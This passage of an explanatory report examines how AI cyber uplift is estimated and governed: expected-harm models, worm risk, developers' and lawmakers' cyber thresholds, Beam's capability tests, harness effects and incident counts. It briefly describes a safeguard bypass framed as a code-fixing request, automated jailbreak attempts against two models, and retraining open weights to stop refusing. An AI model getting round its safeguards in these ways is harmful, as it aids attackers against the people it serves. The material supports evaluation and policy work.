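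Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude, acting as an expert, had reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the team also found a cause in the method. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average.

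### Which stages AI helps with

To find out where the uplift comes from, the team used Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result among its causes. It switches the factors from their values without AI to their values with AI, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages how much each switch adds. Because the factors multiply, the team worked with logarithms, which makes the order irrelevant. If $r_i$ is the ratio for factor $i$, its share of the change is:

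$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln r_i}{\sum_j |\ln r_j|}$$

Applying this method to the table attributes 57% of the uplift to the chance of success, 21% to the number of gangs, 13% to damage and 8% to attempts per gang. The same method attributes 41% of the improvement in the chance of success to running malicious code, 20% to getting in, 17% to gaining administrator rights, 16% to moving between computers and 6% to encryption.

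No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first. If that is right, a count of attacks would miss much of the uplift. The evidence is thin, though, because it depends on Claude's reasoning that gangs would limit their attempts because they fear the police and lack servers. Some of the human experts thought AI could automate the most time-consuming work and allow many more attempts, while others doubted that gangs would want the attention.

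The shares also don't show how large the uplift is. They add up to 100% whether AI raises expected damage by 5% or tenfold, so a stage with a large share matters little if expected damage barely rises.

### Ten times the attempts, or three times the harm

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. AI could change this in two different ways.

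| | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Many more attempts | 10,000 | 0.53% | $100,000 | $5.3 million |
| Better attacks | 1,000 | 10% | $150,000 | $15 million |

In the second row, AI lets the attackers try another 9,000 companies, but nearly all of these have patched their software and only three suffer a break-in. Harm rises by only 6%, although attempts rise tenfold. In the third row, attempts stay the same, but AI doubles the success rate and helps attackers find more valuable data, so harm triples.

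The second row also exposes a problem with efficacy uplift. The ratio is 0.53% divided by 5%, or about 0.1, which seems to mean that AI made the attackers much worse. In fact their original 1,000 attempts work as well as before, and the average fell only because they added poor targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* offers a way around this, which is to calculate the change in harm separately for each route to harm and then add up the changes:

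$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}}\, p_j^{\text{AI}}\, h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0}\, p_j^{0}\, h_j^{0} \right)$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of attempts by route $j$. If the poor targets count as a separate route, the harm from the original attempts doesn't change and the new ones add $300,000. However, the paper's main calculation holds damage per success constant and considers changes in damage only in additional checks. Holding damage constant would put the harm in the third row at $10 million instead of $15 million.

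### NotPetya and the problem of rare disasters

In 2017, Russia attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a worm (malware that spreads between computers by itself) that destroyed data far beyond Ukraine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) judged many published estimates of worm damage unreliable and made their own, estimating NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya would add one to a count of malware families, although the gangs in SaferAI's ransomware scenario without AI would need almost a century to do as much damage.

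Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry, another worm from 2017, at about $1 billion, but an accidental kill switch stopped it after seven hours. They think modest changes to the code of either worm could have raised the damage to around $100 billion.

Losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large events can account for much of the total. This makes recorded losses a poor test of AI uplift over a few years. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a worm that does $10 billion of damage, and AI raises that chance to 15%. Expected damage triples from $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, but there is still a 44% chance of five years without such a worm. Without AI, there would be a 23% chance of at least one in the same five years.

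The tripling in this example matches the result of Halstead and Righetti's survey. They asked security experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" in three months. Such an exploit needs no action from the victim, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on more than 10 million systems. In this scenario, respondents' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, who assumed that anyone could download the AI without safeguards.

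SaferAI's nine scenarios do not include a worm. Its simulation also caps the damage from each attack, so the ransomware scenario cannot produce losses on the scale of NotPetya. SaferAI acknowledges that rare disasters need a separate model.

The model is easier to compare with smaller losses. It implies that, without AI, the 10 gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. But the scaling assumes that all these criminals earn about the same. Ransoms are also only a fifth of the modelled damage, and the comparison does not test the estimates of uplift.

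Those would be difficult to test because losses change so much for other reasons. Chainalysis reported that ransom payments fell 36% in 2024, the year that police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from an attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. The 12% increase in damage per success in the table above would be undetectable among changes of this size. Victims may also need months to add up their costs, and loss figures, like fraud figures, rarely record whether the attacker used AI.

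Focusing on disasters also has a drawback, because cybercrime does much of its harm through many small incidents, as GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out. The paper proposes looking for AI-generated code in malware, following discussions on criminal forums, and tracking changes in employment at fraud operations. Looking for AI-generated code would miss careful malware authors, as counts of AI malware do. Tracking employment looks more promising, because a scam centre that replaces half its staff with AI and keeps the same income has clearly cut its costs.

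### Guesswork, benchmarks and missing defenders

No data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the SaferAI model depends on judgement. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the original figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Even close agreement between models and people would not show that their estimates were accurate.

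Expert forecasts about AI can also go out of date quickly. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to make elite exploits available to moderately skilled hackers in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Anthropic then developed Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

The benchmarks represent real attacks poorly. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests negotiation, so the team used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. Converting scores into ability was also awkward. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. An OpenAI coding agent had solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The team treated the agent as able to solve the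 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The estimators therefore had to imagine an AI that could solve 12 tasks the real one had not, but none of the three hardest tasks it had solved. AISI's simulated networks would be a better input, since a model has to complete many stages of an attack in sequence.

The model also leaves out most of what defenders might do. The team assumes that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards and that potential victims do not improve their security in response. It reasons that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true, but AI has also helped defenders find thousands of software flaws in 2026, and once a flaw is fixed, attackers can no longer use it against updated systems.

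In an online discussion of these models, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter objected that highly profitable attacks would attract more attackers, while heavy losses would push victims to improve their defences. The respondent agreed that treating the factors as independent is a limitation of the models. For example, if AI doubles the chance of success and the extra profit attracts 50% more gangs, expected harm triples. If victims then improve their defences enough to halve the chance of success, harm falls to 1.5 times its original level, even though the AI is just as capable.

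*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the results of this method as "actionable", but the SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now. The team considers the numbers more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first. This caution is sensible because a scenario with a 200-fold range of possible damage could fall above or below almost any dollar limit.

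## Cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks and in law

Despite this uncertainty, AI developers and lawmakers have to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's framework or a law requires additional safeguards. The cyber thresholds below depend on what a model can do, what it costs attackers to do the same, or how much harm could result. None of them uses a count of malware files, phishing messages or CVEs.

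### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

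Both thresholds are based on a model's ability to perform tasks, and the second half of the Critical threshold also requires novelty. OpenAI considers cost and scale earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. One condition for tracking a danger is that nobody could achieve the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with older tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI mentions volume only in its reasons for the High threshold, where it worries that automation could multiply existing kinds of attack. It tests a model to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

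*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, calls the High threshold vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's later *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* partly answers this by explaining that High covers models that can either develop working zero-day exploits or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

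The Critical threshold had its first real use in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, so it could add more and release a model that had crossed its highest threshold.

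Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards for each, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an area to investigate. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry and on risk reports, with rules for external review. In a risk report, Anthropic could weigh evidence of real misuse, such as the 832 banned accounts, alongside test results.

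In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached a cyber threshold if it could cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold. The September 2025 version replaced this cost criterion with uplift large enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The old wording was easier to test, because researchers can compare the cost per success with and without AI. But a threefold saving on a common attack could do far more damage than a tenfold saving on one that nobody wants to carry out. The new wording accounts for this but is harder to test, because it requires an estimate of how attackers will behave. The best public model of expected harm gave a 200-fold range for a single scenario.

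### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law defines a catastrophic risk by harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

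Much of the uplift in the earlier cases would fall outside that definition. A thousand break-ins that each cost $5 million would do $5 billion of damage, though no single incident would come near the limit. A person directed every stage of the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, so that breach would probably not meet the condition about oversight either.

Developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the AI Office. The code lists cyber offence among the risks that every signatory must assess. This covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing their potential impact. Each signatory sets its own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what its models can do.

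| Threshold | Rests on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | task ability | tests of automated attacks or exploitation |
| OpenAI, Critical | task ability and novelty | tests on many well-defended systems |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | cost | cost of attacks with and without AI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | expected harm | tests plus a model of attackers and damage |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | harm and autonomy | an assessment of a possible single incident |
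| EU code, cyber offence | ability and impact | tests against the developer's own tiers |

Both laws use one number, the amount of computation used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> is presumed to pose systemic risk. Both laws otherwise leave developers to decide at what point a model becomes dangerous. This makes the developers' own thresholds more important, but their quality is low. In the assessment of 12 frameworks, every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

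Where developers do give figures, these can differ enormously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The NotPetya worm caused about $10 billion in damage, which is ten times the dollar threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework but far below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

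### How Beam got its "Limited" rating

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) details a cyber assessment by Reflection, an AI company whose first open-weight model is Beam. Reflection rates a model's cyber risk as Critical if it contributes decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broader loss of the balance between attackers and defenders. The contribution must also be one that no released open model, and no frontier model without robust safeguards, could have made. The risk is Limited if the model causes no material shift in that balance and no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

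The main evidence was a set of 50 challenges built by the testing company Irregular. In each, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Forty test individual skills and ten require a long, multi-stage attack. Beam worked alone and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Irregular keeps the challenges private, so Beam could not have memorised the answers.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by Beam | All models tested |
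|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | about half | about half to two-thirds |
| Hard | 14 | second-highest number | one to six each |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | one model solved it |

The two best models solved 31 of the 50. Reflection concluded that Beam could assist with standard attacks but not carry out a difficult intrusion alone, and that its ability was similar to that of comparable open-weight models. It also considered that attackers already have similar tools and that an open release helps defenders, and then rated Beam as Limited.

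The score shows that Beam can do at least this much with the software Reflection gave it. It also allows a rough ranking, but a difference of a few challenges means little, because a model that solves 31 of 50 could plausibly solve anywhere from 48% to 74% of a much larger set of the same kind. The expert tier has one challenge, so its score can only be 0% or 100%.

Neither part of the Critical definition follows from the score. The test included no critical infrastructure or active defenders. It also did not compare human attackers working with and without Beam, although Reflection calls part of the test "a meaningful proxy for cyber-offensive uplift". Using such challenges to measure uplift is a common shortcut. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also does this, and uses complete simulated attacks to measure autonomy. But solving a challenge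 alone demonstrates a model's own skill and doesn't show how much the model would help a person.

Reflection ran a trial with people for biological risk. Ten participants used Beam to plan a hypothetical laboratory task and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. A cyber trial of the same size could easily miss a model that greatly helps a few attackers. Reflection's trial also compared two AI models with each other, so it did not measure how much either helps compared with working without AI.

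Beam failed five of the 14 easy challenges, which most models solved, but did better than nearly all of them on the hard ones. Lack of skill does not readily explain this. Reflection had trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, so it may have refused some challenges. It may also have struggled with the surrounding software or been unlucky. The published results do not separate refusals from failed attempts. If Beam refused some of the five, it is more capable than its score suggests, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train it to stop refusing.

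### When a test becomes too easy

Reflection describes the easy challenges as effectively saturated, meaning that most models solve nearly all of them. Including them in a total can hide the differences that matter. Suppose two models each solve 25 of the 50 challenges:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Model B | 9 | 10 | 6 | 25 |

A threshold set at 30 would clear both models, even though the second is more worrying, because the total gives easy and hard challenges the same weight.

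Tests can also saturate quickly. OpenAI reported that its models' score on challenges of this kind rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, too high for another rise of that size. A perfect score could come from a model that only just solves the hardest task or from one that could do far more. A saturated test can therefore show that a model has reached some level of ability, but not that it remains below a higher one.

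This affects who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical ability, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had it. Reflection instead treated the steep drop in Beam's performance between medium and hard challenges as sufficient evidence that the model was not an autonomous attacker. That inference is reasonable while models still struggle with hard challenges, but it would fail once they began to solve them.

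### A baseline that rises with every release

It makes sense to compare a new model with those already available, because withholding it protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. But the existing models may also be dangerous. Kimi K3, which Reflection compared with Beam in its biology tests, has completed one of AISI's simulated break-ins.

The baseline also rises. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 10% more effective than the previous one did, and every developer judges 10% immaterial. After ten releases, attackers are 2.6 times as effective, although every developer has reported no material change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

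A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids the problem but becomes less realistic each year, because an attacker who cannot use one AI model will now use another. A developer could publish both this comparison, which shows how much the danger has grown since a fixed date, and a comparison with the best available alternative, which shows how much withholding one model would reduce the danger.

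### Nine flaws and a very small model

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US export-control directive from June 2026, based on a disputed capability claim, that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to comply. It understood the reason for the directive to be a way around its safeguards that amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

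There was no agreed way to measure how much the method added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for such methods. A method scores 0 if a publicly available tool, with equivalent software around it, gives the same result in a reasonable time and without extra expert help.

The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, can make a very large difference. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with copies of a model small enough to run on a laptop. The full system worked in two phases.

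1. Pattern-matching rules and copies of the model with different roles searched the source code for likely flaws.
2. The system ran the program on inputs that people had prepared and the model had altered, while a standard tool detected memory errors.

The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the hand-made parts, including the pattern rules and the prepared inputs. Without them, the model identified two of the nine faulty lines, classified only one of them correctly, and could not produce any input that triggered a flaw.

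Reporting nine out of nine as the model's score would credit the model with work that conventional software did. The study is limited because it used one program and one very small model, and the researchers had refined their system on the same nine flaws over five versions. They do not claim that the system would do as well on other software. But the effect is not confined to small models. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a project in which the same model passed from 20% to 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness.

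The comparison they ran also leaves half of the question open. Removing the software from around the model shows what the software contributes. Uplift requires the opposite comparison, in which the attacker keeps the software and loses the model:

$$\text{model's uplift} = \frac{\text{result with software and model}}{\text{result with software alone}}$$

Suppose the software alone finds seven flaws, the model alone finds none, and together they find nine. The model's uplift is 9/7, or about 1.3. If the software alone finds only one, the uplift is 9. A test of the model alone would give zero in both cases. In the real experiment, conventional parts of the system accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the search had also found the one flaw credited to the model's reading of the code, so the model's uplift was probably small.

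A release threshold should be based on how the model performs in the best harness a realistic attacker could build, compared with what that attacker could do with the same harness and an older model. Reflection tested Beam in its own general-purpose harness, which it had not tuned for hacking. It acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score substantially, but doubts that this would change its conclusion. The fourfold range in the AgentFlow comparison is a reason for more caution, especially since Reflection cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

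Developers can't test every harness that others will build, so Riegler and colleagues argue that part of the duty to assess should fall on whoever assembles the complete system. They find no clear place for that person in the AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses none. Although criminals would ignore a duty to assess, its purpose is to make the companies and testers who publish capability figures state which part of the system produced them.

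### Counts as triggers

A simple public number has advantages over the many thresholds that are vague. Anyone can check whether it has passed a limit, and a developer under commercial pressure cannot reinterpret it. An outside organisation can publish it, which matters when the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. A count would also track something that thresholds are supposed to prevent, since OpenAI's stated reason for its High threshold includes a rise in the volume of attacks. Such a rise after a release would matter even if earlier tests had suggested the model was safe.

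The published counts would make poor triggers for safeguards. A limit on monthly CVEs would have been exceeded in 2026 largely because defenders were finding more flaws. It would not have shown which developer had to act, because no public total separates one model's effect from its competitors'. It would also give developers a reason to stop helping defenders, because every flaw a programme like Glasswing reported would bring the total closer to the limit. And the organisations that assign CVE numbers could raise or lower the total by splitting or merging entries.

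Success rates from controlled tests can also mislead. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts to get harmful help from each of two older models. An AI judge counted 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40.0% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read the responses the judge had counted as successes and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all attempts on GPT-4o and in none on Claude. The judge had often counted Claude's refusals as compliance. Based on the judge's figures, a rule that rejected any model above 30% would have rejected both. Only one person reviewed the responses, but automated graders using a published scoring guide also found a wide gap between the models.

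Counts are better suited to prompting an investigation, where a false alarm does less harm. Suppose attackers make a real gain in one calendar quarter in ten. A count sets off an alarm in 80% of those quarters, and also in 30% of the others because of changes in reporting. Over 100 quarters, the count would set off 8 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be correct. That is enough to justify a few weeks of analysts' time, but not to justify withdrawing a model that many businesses use.

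The investigators would first check whether the counting rules or the sources had changed. If not, they could look for a similar rise in break-ins or losses, search the developer's logs for related activity, and repeat the capability tests with the newest harnesses. A framework could set how large a rise starts this process and a deadline for publishing the findings. After a rise that large, the developer would have to investigate and explain itself, but the decision about safeguards would depend on what the investigators found.

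A count of confirmed attacks that used a particular model would be more relevant than any general total, but it depends on how closely the developer monitors for them. If the count automatically triggered burdensome restrictions, the developer with the best monitoring would face them first. The attacks can also be counted only after the model is released. The developer of a hosted model can still respond by tightening its safeguards or closing accounts. With an open-weight model like Beam, other people already have copies, and defenders have to do most of the remaining work.
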